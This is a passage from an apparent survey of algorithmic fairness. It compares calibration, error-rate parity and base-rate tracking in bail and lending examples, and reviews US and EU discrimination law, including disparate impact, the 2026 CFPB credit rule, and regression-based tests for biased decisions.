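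Long also imagines a programme that pays cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Equalizing false positive rates would still require a higher threshold for the group with the higher base rate. In the running example, 348 members of A at 40% risk would get no payment, while every member of B at the same risk would get one. Long thinks fairness gives no reason to do this, not even one that other considerations might outweigh.

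He thinks parity is appealing because it resembles a fair lottery. If the organizers of a caving trip know that 50 men and 100 women are eligible, and they have to leave out 30 of them, each of them should have the same one-in-five chance of missing out. But a judge does not know which defendants are harmless, so when base rates differ, the judge can give harmless people equal odds only by applying different thresholds to people at equal risk.

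The argument's weak point is its first step, which assumes that the evidence about a person would be the same if they belonged to the other group. That is true of the student, whose paper would be the same in either class. But a defendant who imagines belonging to another race may imagine a shorter criminal record, because the police would have stopped him less often, and this gives him a good reason to prefer the other group. Long would correct the score if arrests overstate how often one group offends, but that does not help a harmless person whose record is accurate but misleading.

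### Defences of error-rate parity

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that equal predictive accuracy mainly concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness also concerns what the judge does. According to Loi and Heitz's *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2021), she argues for equal error rates when unequal rates imply that the moral importance of wrongly punishing someone, relative to wrongly sparing someone, depends on group membership.

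This makes the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate important. Hedden notes that Hellman treats a difference in this ratio between groups as possible evidence of unfairness, so the coin case, where the ratios are 3 and 1, does not refute her. But such a difference can be very poor evidence. Under the single-threshold rule, the ratio is about 15 in group A and 1.2 in group B, although the decision maker weighs the two kinds of error the same way in both groups.

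The philosopher David Gray Grant makes the stronger claim, in a 2023 paper, that procedural fairness requires a revised form of error-rate parity. His error rates compare a decision with whether the person qualified for it when the judge or lender made it, rather than with what happened later, as the usual rates do. In a bail case, a defendant might qualify for detention if their disposition to offend was strong enough to justify it. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu 2024) cites Grant's paper among the defences of criteria that other philosophers have dismissed.

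Predicting heads for a 75% coin is correct on this definition even if the coin lands tails. The method in the coin case therefore makes no errors in either room, so Hedden's second premise is false for Grant's criterion. The single-threshold rule also makes no errors in the running example if the exact scores are people's real chances of the bad outcome.

Grant's criterion makes a difference when the evidence is poor. Suppose a bank knows only whether applicants live in the East or the West, the two districts in the earlier lending example, and the risks of 10%, 40% and 70% are the applicants' real chances of default. The bank refuses 130 of the 200 applicants in A at 10% risk (65%), but only 20 of the 600 such applicants in B (3%). It uses all the information it has, and its scores are calibrated, but a safe applicant in A is far more likely than one in B to be refused because the bank knows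 too little.

Grant suggests that such patterns are common, because disadvantage often leaves people with evidence that makes them look riskier than they are, such as few legitimate economic opportunities. Long's argument does not account for this legitimate grievance. However, nobody can observe dispositions directly, so an auditor could not compute Grant's error rates from court records. Equalizing those rates also generally conflicts with calibration when base rates differ.

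In *Fairness Interventions in Classification*, Souverain and Égré (2024) offer a narrower defence of error-rate parity, comparing it with equal shares. In their American data from 1994, 4% of people under 29 earned more than $50,000, compared with 24% of those aged 29 to 37. They argue that a fair correction should account for such differences in outcomes instead of forcing a model to predict high incomes equally often in both groups. This is a good argument against equal shares, but it doesn't favour error-rate parity over calibration, which also accounts for outcomes.

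### Whether a score must mean the same thing for everyone

The coin case does not count against calibration, but that does not show that fairness requires it. The argument for requiring it is that, without calibration, the same score can correspond to different risks for different groups. In an example from Long, a score of 8 corresponds to an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and 60% for black defendants. A judge who uses one cut-off score for everyone then applies a lower risk threshold to black defendants, as with the COMPAS scores of women in Florida. Long concludes that fairness requires calibration once the thresholds themselves are appropriate.

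Calibration within groups can conflict with ignoring group membership. Hedden imagines two rooms of unlabeled coins, where every coin has a 10% chance of heads in one room and a 30% chance in the other. Because the coins have no labels, a score can match the frequency of heads in each room only if it takes the room into account. Hedden would rather give up blindness to group membership than calibration.

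Hu objects that calibration cannot guarantee that a score means the same thing for two individuals, because everyone belongs to many groups. In her example, Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, has a score of 8. The scores are calibrated by race, age and combinations of the two, but not by sex.

| People who score 8 | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
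| 20-year-old white women | 70% |

Each row suggests a different meaning for Emily's score. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many classes, each with its own frequency, and the frequencies do not determine which class is right for her. Checking more groups reduces the problem but does not remove it, because any imperfect score is wrong for at least one group, the people it gets wrong. Someone with a general method for finding the right class could look up Emily's probability there and would not need calibration.

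The problem is easy to miss in Hedden's and Long's examples because the people in them have no characteristics other than their room or class, and each of Hedden's coins is labeled with its correct probability of landing heads.

A decision maker can partly answer Hu by using everything on record, which gives an estimate of 70% for Emily. Hu replies that limited information may force this choice on someone without making it a good one. Her objection shows that calibration by race does not guarantee each person an accurate score. It is a weaker objection to calibration as a test for groups. Among people with a score of 8 in her example, 92.5% of men and 67.5% of women have the outcome, so a judge who detains them all detains women at a lower average risk than men, whatever Emily's own probability is.

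### Film recommendations, bail and hiring

Loi and Heitz argue that whether miscalibration is unfair depends on how people use the score. They equate unfairness with wrongful discrimination. On their account, a practice that involves no hostility or belief in a group's inferiority is wrongful discrimination only if it leaves members of a socially important group worse off.

In their first case, a website tells its users how likely they are to enjoy a film. Watching a film is worth +1 to someone who enjoys it and −1 to someone who doesn't, so users should watch any film they have more than a 50% chance of enjoying. The website gives women the exact chances but gives men wrong ones without their knowledge. If a man sees 60% when the real figure is 40%, he watches the film and loses 0.2 on average. Equal error rates wouldn't solve this, because men's mistakes could still be worse than women's.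 If men have a 10% chance of enjoying the films they watch by mistake and women have a 40% chance, men lose an average of 0.8 per mistake and women lose 0.2.

The case is convincing, but women do better because their scores are exact, and calibration doesn't require exact scores. Suppose half the films have a 90% chance of pleasing a user and the other half have a 10% chance. Scores of 50% for every film are calibrated but don't help the user choose. Scores of 80% for the first half and 20% for the second are miscalibrated, but a user who relies on them still chooses correctly for every film.

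In Loi and Heitz's second case, a judge uses labels of high and low risk, with different thresholds for men and women that equalize both error rates. The labels are not calibrated, because men and women have different base rates. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each harmless person in prison and none for anyone else. Harmless men and harmless women then suffer the same average harm, so Loi and Heitz find no discrimination.

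The rule in the running example that equalizes both error rates has the same structure. People labeled high risk have a 70% chance of the bad outcome in A and a 47.7% chance in B, while harmless people have a 22.2% chance of detention in either group. But the harm is equal only when averaged over harmless people. Wrongfully detained people make up 12% of everyone in A and 16.7% of everyone in B, because a larger share of B is harmless. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that other ways of measuring harm might lead to other requirements.

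Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, compares courts with employers. In the example, 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Because past sexism kept women from gaining experience, 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. The hiring committee correctly judges 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified applicants of each sex. It approves 194 men, of whom 162 (84%) are qualified, and 66 women, of whom 18 (27%) are qualified.

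The committee's error rates are equal, but its verdicts are badly miscalibrated. Researchers often test employers for bias by sending out identical applications under male and female names, and they would find none here. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would agree that there is no bias. If so, fairness in hiring does not require calibration, and he finds no good reason for courts to be different. He argues that none of the factors he considers (the use of an algorithm, the difference between harms and benefits, the kind of evidence and the role of the state) explains why miscalibration would be unfair in court but not in hiring.

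He adds that a defender of calibration might have to call the procedure unfair to men even if the committee gave men bonus points for being men, as long as the men it approved were more often qualified than the women it approved. That conclusion is hard to accept. He suggests that miscalibration is unfair unless it results from different base rates, though in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) he allows that perhaps neither calibration nor error-rate parity defines fairness.

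Lippert-Rasmussen also turns Long's argument against calibration. An unqualified man has a 10% chance of approval and would have the same chance as a woman, so miscalibration gives him no reason to wish he were one. The argument can be used against both criteria because it depends on what people keep when they imagine belonging to another group:

- If they keep their application or record, they would fare the same under any procedure that ignores group membership, however badly calibrated it is.
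- If they keep their level of risk, miscalibration can give them a complaint. In Long's example, a black defendant at 60% risk scores 8, and a white defendant at the same risk might score only 6.
- If they keep only the fact that they are harmless, unequal false positive rates can give them a complaint.

Asking what people would prefer doesn't settle which comparison is the right one.

### Base-rate tracking and other replacements

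In 2022, Benjamin Eva proposed a different criterion, base-rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to match the difference between their base rates. The idea is that only a real difference between groups can justify treating them differently. Hu reproduces Eva's example of an insurer that scores drivers by credit history alone, with equal numbers in each row.

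| Driver | Credit | Risk score | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Good | 5% | 3.75% |
| Young | Bad | 10% | 3.75% |
| Old | Good | 5% | 2.5% |
| Old | Bad | 10% | 5% |

The scores are not calibrated by age. Among drivers with a score of 5%, older drivers are safer than younger ones, and among those with a score of 10%, they are riskier. Eva argues that these errors offset each other, so the scores are fair to both age groups. Both groups have an average score of 7.5% and a base rate of 3.75%, so the scores satisfy base-rate tracking.

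Hu replies that an older driver with good credit gets little comfort from learning that older drivers with bad credit do better than they should. The scores also seem unfair to younger drivers, since those with bad credit get twice the score of those with good credit but are no riskier. These are strong objections to treating base-rate tracking as sufficient for fairness, though it could still be necessary.

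In the running example, the exact scores average 46% in A and 25% in B, which matches the 21-point difference in base rates. The redlining bank's scores and the pooled scores have the same averages, so they also satisfy base-rate tracking. Any score that matches the frequency of the outcome in each group satisfies it, so the new criterion excludes no score that this stronger form of calibration allows.

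Base-rate tracking also conflicts with balanced scores when base rates are unequal. It requires the groups' average scores to differ by as much as their base rates, and the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues needs only this condition to show that balanced scores require perfect prediction. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose another weakening of calibration, called Spanning, which is compatible with equal error rates outside trivial cases.

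### Fair predictions and fair decisions

Beigang (2022), in *On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive and allocative fairness*, tries to resolve some of these conflicts by assessing predictions and decisions separately. A prediction aims at accuracy and is unfair if it contains systematic errors about a group. A decision distributes a benefit or burden and is unfair if it conflicts with principles of distributive justice.

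Suppose an analyst in the running example reports the exact scores, and a legislature then adopts the equal-false-positive rule because it wants harmless people in both groups to bear the same risk of detention. The scores are calibrated and the decisions have equal false positive rates, so each stage meets its own standard, but people at 40% risk still get different decisions depending on their group. Separating prediction from decision helps show that the dispute is about the legislature's choice and not the analyst's scores, but it does not settle the dispute.

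Hedden's argument depends heavily on this separation. His argument concerns the fairness of predictions, and he explicitly allows that different thresholds for different groups might be a good response to unjust consequences. He compares this to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers, where it may be best to keep the charge and cut taxes on low earners. The coin case therefore does not show that the equal-false-positive rule is unfair. That conclusion requires an argument about decisions, such as Long's, which does not depend on the separation. Hellman relies on a similar distinction between belief and action, but uses it to argue that calibration is less important.

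Scholars disagree about how sharp the separation is. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz hold that the discrimination attributed to COMPAS arises only when judges act on its scores. *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) defends the opposite view, that predictive models are subject to standards of justice distinct from those for decisions. The film example falls between the two views, because the website makes no decision for its users, but its wrong scores lead them to choose badly.

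Loi (2023) proposes that decisions should give the same statistical prospects to people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes, whatever their race or sex. If the relevant feature is being harmless, this principle requires equal false positive rates. If the relevant feature is true risk, people with a 40% risk should have the same chance of detention in both groups, as they do under the single-threshold rule.

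## Disparate treatment and disparate impact in law

American courts examine a lender's or a judge's decisions for disparate treatment and, in some areas of law, for disparate impact, not for calibration or error-rate parity. The two doctrines can conflict because the easiest way to reduce a harmful effect on a group is often to take group membership into account, which can itself be disparate treatment.

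### Purpose and effect

The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., challenged a written test that they failed about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court upheld the test because an unequal effect alone does not violate the Constitution. The applicants had to show a discriminatory purpose. Three years later, in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, the Court explained that discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy at least partly "because of" the harm it does to a group, not merely "in spite of" that harm.

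When a government openly sorts people by race, courts presume that the policy is illegal unless it is necessary for a compelling public interest, and challengers don't have to prove hostility. Some race-conscious university admissions programmes used to meet this standard, but the Supreme Court rejected Harvard's in 2023. The constitutional rule applies only to governments, but statutes extend the ban on disparate treatment to private lenders, employers and landlords.

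The doctrine of disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). In 1955 the Duke Power Company began to require a high school diploma for promotion, which made most of its black employees ineligible. The Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and held the requirement illegal, whatever the company's motive. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that the disparity would have been legal if the diploma had been necessary for doing the job well.

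The disparate impact doctrine applies only where a statute provides for it. The Supreme Court has recognized it for employment, age discrimination at work and housing, according to the CFPB's new credit regulation, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Court read the civil rights law that covers federally funded bodies, including most police departments, as banning only intentional discrimination. Under federal law, a driver who objects to a search or a defendant who objects to detention therefore usually has to show disparate treatment.

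### Taste-based and statistical discrimination

Economists classify discrimination by what the decision maker gains or loses. Taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker described in 1957, reduces the decision maker's profit, as it did for the redlining bank. In statistical discrimination, which Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow analysed in the early 1970s, the decision maker uses group membership because it helps predict an outcome. For example, a car insurer may charge men more because they have more accidents.

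The lender in the running example gains 35 on a repaid loan and loses 65 on a default. Suppose it knows nothing about its 2,000 applicants. Lending to all of them would lose 1,000, so it lends to nobody. If it then learns which group each applicant belongs to, it can earn 10,000 by lending to everyone in B and refusing everyone in A. This is both statistical discrimination and disparate treatment. If A and B are races, it is illegal regardless of how much the lender earns or whether it dislikes members of A.

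Taste-based discrimination does not match a legal category either. Becker's definition includes employers who reject good applicants because they do not know how efficient those applicants really are, and such ignorance is not a discriminatory purpose.

| Lender's practice | In economics | In US law |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses profitable applicants in A out of dislike | Taste-based | Disparate treatment |
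| Refuses A because its members default more often | Statistical | Disparate treatment |
| Scores people by district because nobody thought of using credit histories | Taste-based, in Becker's broad sense | No disparate treatment, but possible disparate impact |
| Refuses everyone with a true risk of 35% or more | Neither | Lawful, unless an equally good alternative harms A less |

Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that a well-chosen threshold on true risk avoids both taste-based discrimination and unjustified disparate impact. But estimating true risk accurately may require information about the protected trait, and using that information may be disparate treatment.

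European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Under the EU's race equality directive of 2000 and Britain's Equality Act 2010, direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait. A good motive or sound statistics are generally no defence, although the law is more lenient about distinctions by age. Indirect discrimination is applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the decision maker can justify the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on statistics, so the car insurer in the economists' standard example would be breaking EU law.

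### Leaving the trait out

The obvious way to avoid disparate treatment is to use a blind score, which is the same for any two people who differ only in the protected trait. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call the requirement to use such a score "anti-classification."

Women often reoffend less than men with similar criminal histories, so the sex-blind COMPAS scores in Broward County overstated women's risk. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5, and the gap was about two points across the scale. A court with a cut-off of 6 would jail those women and release those men.

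Such a court could detain fewer people, especially women, without any loss of public safety if it took sex into account. Corbett-Davies and colleagues conclude that relying on the blind score amounts to taste-based discrimination against women. That is right in Becker's sense, since the court gives up something of value. But it would be hard to accuse a judge of a discriminatory purpose for using the score because it ignored sex. Some judges apparently discount women's scores mentally, which may be more accurate but puts sex back into the decision with no record of how much weight it had.

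A blind rule can also hide a discriminatory purpose. Until the 1960s, American officials used literacy tests, which did not mention race, to keep black citizens from voting. This is why some people also want to exclude proxies, features that stand in for the protected trait. But almost every useful predictor is correlated with race or sex to some degree. In the running example, 900 of the 1,100 people in the East belong to A, so district is strong evidence of group membership, but it also helps predict risk. The law treats a feature as a proxy if the decision maker intends it as a replacement for the trait. This test works reasonably well for a person, whose motives a court can investigate, but much less well for a model that selected a feature from thousands because it improved the predictions.

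### Putting the trait in

Wisconsin has dealt with the gender gap by using separate risk assessment tools for men and women. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued that a court had violated his right to due process by considering a COMPAS assessment that took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, holding that using gender promoted accuracy "that ultimately inures to the benefit of the justice system including defendants".

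Loomis had not made an equal protection claim, and the court did not decide one, but it wrote that if gender makes the assessment more accurate, using it serves defendants and institutions "rather than a discriminatory purpose". *Craig v. Boren* (1976) suggests that accuracy may not always be enough. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state's figures showed that police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of women. Sex did predict arrests, but the law restricted all young men because of the 2%. A risk assessment that combines sex with a person's own record is easier to defend, since sex only adjusts the estimate. Using race would be harder to defend than using sex because courts require a stronger justification for it.

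Lenders have less freedom than Wisconsin's courts. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination by sex or marital status in any aspect of a credit transaction, and Congress added race, religion, national origin and age in 1976. A lender that found women to be safer borrowers than men with the same credit history could not raise women's scores on that basis. Age is a partial exception, because Congress lets lenders use it in statistically sound credit scores as long as they do not count old age against an applicant.

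In her 2020 article defending error-rate parity, discussed in the previous section, Deborah Hellman also argues that the law restricts the use of race in algorithms less than developers assume. On her view, courts do not treat every use of racial information as a suspect classification. Using race to decide which other facts matter may be lawful even where scoring someone as riskier because of race would not be. For example, if frequent changes of address predicted missed hearings for white defendants but not for black defendants, a developer could count them only for white defendants.

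This is a sensible distinction, and it would allow developers to correct scores that are misleading about one group. But defendants with the same record would still get different scores because of their race, and after the 2023 Harvard decision a developer would take a considerable legal risk by relying on the distinction. The argument is even weaker for lenders, because the credit statute is worded so broadly.

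### Different thresholds for different groups

Under the equal-false-positive rule, the decision maker flags 13% of the people at 40% risk in group A and all of those in group B. If A and B are races, this is clearly disparate treatment. In 1991, Congress banned a similar practice in hiring by prohibiting employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, by race or sex.

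The law makes no exception for different cut-off scores that treat people of equal risk equally. If a Broward County court detained men who scored 5 or more and women who scored 7 or more, it would apply two cut-off scores but roughly one risk threshold. The equal-false-positive rule applies two risk thresholds. Both policies make the result depend openly on group membership, although an economist would distinguish sharply between removing a double standard, as the court's policy would, and creating one, as the equal-false-positive rule does.

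Credit law used to give for-profit lenders some room to deliberately favour groups defined by traits such as race or sex. They could do this through special purpose credit programmes, which lend to a class of people who would probably not qualify, or would get worse terms, under the lender's usual standards. Under the CFPB's 2026 rule, for-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define the class.

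Some researchers have tried to avoid the conflict by training a model with information about group membership, then withholding it when the model scores people. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2018), Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley showed that such a model still treats groups differently, through features correlated with group membership. In a simulated hiring example, the model raised the share of women hired by favouring long hair, which helped long-haired men and hurt short-haired women.

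The same thing happens in the running example if the lender knows everyone's exact risk and district but not their group. It could shrink the gap in refusals by lending to people at 40% risk who live in the East, where most of A lives, but not to those in the West. The share refused would fall from 80% to 43% in A and from 40% to 30% in B. But the lender would still refuse the 30 members of A at 40% risk who live in the West, while it would now lend to 100 members of B at the same risk in the East.

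Hiding the groups also reduces profit. The lender earns 17,650, compared with 20,000 under the single-threshold rule. A lender that could see the groups could achieve the same gap of 13 percentage points by refusing 53% of A and 40% of B, and would earn 18,650. Lipton and colleagues prove a general result of this kind and conclude that open differences in treatment are better than concealed ones. Their case is strong on grounds of efficiency and honesty, but American law often forbids open differences in treatment.

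### The three-step test

Courts usually assess a disparate impact claim in three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice has a disproportionately harmful effect on a protected group.
2. The defendant shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would meet the need with less disparity.

The old commentary to the credit regulation described the same test, which required that the lender's need could not "reasonably be achieved as well" by means with a less disparate impact.

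Suppose a member of A sues the redlining bank. The plaintiff can easily meet step one, because the bank refuses a far larger share of A than of B. The bank replies that people in the East default much more often than people in the West, which may well satisfy step two. At step three, the plaintiff points to the single-threshold rule.

| Policy | Refused in A | Refused in B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
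| Redlining bank | 90% | 20% | 14,400 |
| Single-threshold rule | 80% | 40% | 20,000 |
| Single threshold, except that people at 40% risk in the East get loans | 43% | 30% | 17,650 |

The single-threshold rule has a smaller gap than the bank's rule and earns more, so the bank should lose. Nobody has to prove why the bank ignored incomes and credit histories. This is an advantage of disparate-impact doctrine, because the bank's scores are calibrated and its hit rates are equal, so tests of calibration and hit rates would not flag it.

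Suppose the defendant is the single-threshold lender. It refuses twice as large a share of A as of B, but the third policy would cost it 12% of its profit, so it could argue that that policy does not meet its needs as well. Most courts would probably agree. The answer is less obvious if the cost is 1%, and there is no formula for how much profit a lender must give up.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

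The third step is especially important for machine learning, because developers can often build many models that are about equally accurate but refuse different people. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Black, Koepke and colleagues therefore argued that companies should have a duty to search for a less discriminatory model before they use one. A lender that stops at the first accurate model may be causing a disparity that it could have avoided with almost no loss of accuracy.

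A search may fail to find a better model even though one exists. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun addressed this problem in 2024 for simple linear models. Their algorithm either finds a model that reduces the disparity without reducing performance or certifies that no model of that type does. The certificate does not cover more flexible models or information that the lender never collected. In the redlining case, the better alternative depends on data that the bank left out.

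A developer who compares hundreds of models on the same records will also find some that show a small disparity by luck and lose that advantage with new applicants. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas argued in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025) that a purely numerical definition fails for this reason and that the law needs a standard of reasonableness. They also identified mathematical and computational limits on the search, but found these limits weak, so they do little to justify not searching at all.

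### The 2026 credit rule

In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which makes it federal policy "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible. The order directed agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws that include such liability, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a statute, but agencies can stop enforcing disparate-impact liability and rewrite their own regulations.

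The CFPB published its new credit rule on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. Since 1977 the regulation had stated that Congress intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, to apply to credit. The new text states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for one. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged.

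Its main reason is the wording of the credit statute. Under the Fair Housing Act, no one may refuse to sell or rent a home, or "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race, and the Supreme Court read that phrase in 2015 as referring to effects. The credit statute prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and contains no comparable phrase. The CFPB adds that the 1977 regulation relied entirely on reports by congressional committees, which are not law.

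The bureau also argues that the old rule worked against the statute's purpose. It says a lender that fears liability for unequal results may consider race when designing its policies, or may avoid new policies that would expand access to credit. If that leads to deliberate racial balancing, the bureau believes it could violate the Constitution.

Opponents reply that *Griggs* used the phrase "on the basis of" to describe disparate impact, and that a 1976 Senate report named *Griggs* as a guide for applying the credit statute. They also argue that the Act's punitive damages provision, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional, would make little sense if every violation had to be intentional. The bureau answers that there are degrees of intent, from recklessness to deliberate malice.

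Their best precedent is a 2015 Supreme Court decision on another part of the Fair Housing Act, the one covering mortgages. The Court held that this part allows disparate impact claims, even though it prohibits discrimination "because of" race and also lacks any wording about effects. The bureau answers that the same section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, and that this exemption would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal. The exemptions in the credit statute, by contrast, cover the direct use of traits such as age. This distinction is reasonable, but the Court explained its reading of the mortgage provision so briefly that it is hard to know how much the exemption mattered.

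Lower court decisions give limited guidance. The bureau counts two federal appeals courts that accepted disparate impact claims under the credit statute, though the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds, and two that assumed without deciding that such claims were possible. Opponents say regulators and courts have agreed for fifty years, while the bureau says there has been very little analysis of the statute's text. The bureau's own reading does not bind judges, who must interpret statutes for themselves under a 2024 Supreme Court decision.

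### Lawsuits, other agencies and the states

The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026 to overturn the rule. Its complaint challenges the bureau's reading of the statute, cost-benefit analysis and handling of comments, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the consumer advocacy group NCLC. The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to NCLC's announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund represent the plaintiffs in that suit. No ruling in either case had been reported by early December 2026.

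The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The federal housing department proposed in January to repeal its own disparate impact regulation. Repeal would not end disparate impact liability for mortgage lenders, because the Supreme Court based that liability on the Fair Housing Act itself, and private plaintiffs can still sue.

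State law also remains in force, and some states are expanding it. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong credit discrimination laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may be illegal there, and Maryland added protections against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. In September, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reported that California's legislature had passed a bill to strengthen enforcement.

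The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to stop New Jersey's rules, which took effect in late 2025 and which its lawyers consider the most aggressive in the country (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). For now, a lender's obligations depend heavily on the type of loan and the state. A national mortgage lender still has to justify unequal effects under federal law, while a company that offers only car loans may have to do so in some states and not in others.

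### What lenders can still test

Most large lenders therefore still have good reason to measure how their models affect different groups. Outside mortgage lending, federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask applicants about race, so lenders commonly estimate it from names and addresses. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that this remains lawful. The bureau declined, saying that the guidance needed would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority to advise on other laws. The rule neither bans such testing nor gives lenders a safe harbour for it.

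Acting on the results is riskier. The new commentary still treats a neutral criterion as disparate treatment if it functions as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected trait. This covers intent to help as well as intent to harm. If A and B were races, a lender that relaxed its standards in the East to approve more members of A would probably be using district as a proxy. A lender that replaced district with credit histories because they predicted default better would face much less legal risk, even though this would also shrink the gap between the groups.

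A lender that has two equally accurate models and chooses the one with the smaller gap falls between these cases. Under the three-step test, the lender should make this choice. Under the bureau's reasoning, someone could object that race determined it. The objection seems weak if both models apply the same standard to every applicant and neither uses a feature selected to favour a group, but the bureau has not said so. A cautious lender would look for alternatives while developing the model, keep only features with a documented relation to default, and record the business reason for its choice.

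The rule also changes how far a regulator can rely on statistics. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported that discrimination claims would now require evidence such as emails showing intentional bias. The bureau's own explanation is less strict. Lenders' representatives asked it to declare that statistical imbalances alone can never establish disparate treatment, but it left that question to the courts.

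Refusal rates of 80% and 40% are poor evidence of intent, since the single-threshold rule produces them without any double standard. The redlining bank's results are more suspicious, because the bank gives up 5,600 in profit by ignoring information it already has, but its managers may just be incompetent. Becker would have called the bank's conduct discrimination either way, but a court applying the new rule would need some reason to believe that the managers meant to exclude members of A.

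## Benchmark tests and outcome tests

A double standard is easy to prove when the decision maker has written it down, but most lenders, judges and police officers do not. An outsider sees only whom they flagged and, sometimes, the outcome. Researchers use two kinds of test to infer the thresholds from this information. A benchmark test compares how often the decision maker flags members of each group, while an outcome test compares how often those decisions turn out to be right.

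### Comparing decision rates

The simplest benchmark test compares Pr(D = 1 | G) across groups. A gap may exist only because the groups differ in risk, so analysts usually adjust for recorded characteristics such as income or credit history, typically with a regression.

A fair comparison of traffic stops requires knowing the racial mix of the drivers officers could have stopped, which is hard to estimate. Simoiu and colleagues describe several attempts. Some researchers use drivers who were not at fault in two-car crashes as a sample of drivers on the road. Others look at stops made after dark, when officers can't easily see a driver's race.

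Adjustment can go wrong in two opposite ways. The first is omitted-variable bias, which arises when the analyst leaves out a legitimate factor that is more common in one group. For example, if officers search evasive drivers and nobody records evasiveness, a difference in evasiveness between groups will look like a difference in treatment. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), an audit of peer review, compares acceptance rates for papers with equal review scores and acknowledges this problem. The people making the decisions had also read the full reviews and the authors' replies, which may have given them good reasons to treat papers with equal scores differently.

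Included-variable bias arises when the analyst adjusts for a variable that should not count. The legal scholar Ian Ayres explains it with *Griggs*, the case about Duke Power's diploma requirement. A regression that adjusted for diplomas would probably have shown a smaller racial gap, but the diploma requirement was the practice being challenged. The redlining bank in the running example would pass a test that adjusted for district, because it decides by district alone and no gap between groups A and B would remain after the adjustment.

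Analysts cannot avoid both errors by choosing variables carefully, because many variables are only partly legitimate. A postcode, for example, helps predict default but also reveals race. Ayres suggested including such variables but capping their influence at a justifiable level. This is sensible in principle, but Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019) point out in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* that it is difficult to decide where to set the cap.

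### Adjusting for risk alone

Jung and colleagues' own solution, risk-adjusted regression, lets each variable count only as far as it predicts the outcome. It has three steps:

1. Estimate everyone's risk from all the recorded information, including group membership, with a model fitted to the people whose outcomes are known.
2. Compare decision rates between groups among people with the same estimated risk, adjusting for nothing else.
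3. Calculate how much the result could change if decision makers had also used information that nobody recorded.

Group membership belongs in the first step because leaving it out can distort the estimates, as it did for women in the COMPAS data. The second step fits the equation

log-odds of being flagged = θ(g) + f(r)

where r is estimated risk, f is a curve that the analyst chooses to suit the data, and θ(g) is the remaining effect of belonging to group g. The analyst sets θ to zero for one group. If it is above zero for another, the decision maker flags that group more often at equal risk.

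This comparison correctly shows no gap for the single-threshold rule. For the redlining bank, it shows a large gap at every level of risk. Among people at 40% risk, for example, the bank refuses 370 of 400 in A (93%) and 100 of 300 in B (33%).

Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. An officer who suspects that a stopped pedestrian has a weapon may frisk them, meaning pat down their outer clothing. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The researchers used frisks from 2008 and 2009 to model the chance of finding a weapon, then estimated that chance for everyone stopped in 2010 and 2011.

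| Odds of a frisk, relative to white pedestrians | Black | Hispanic |
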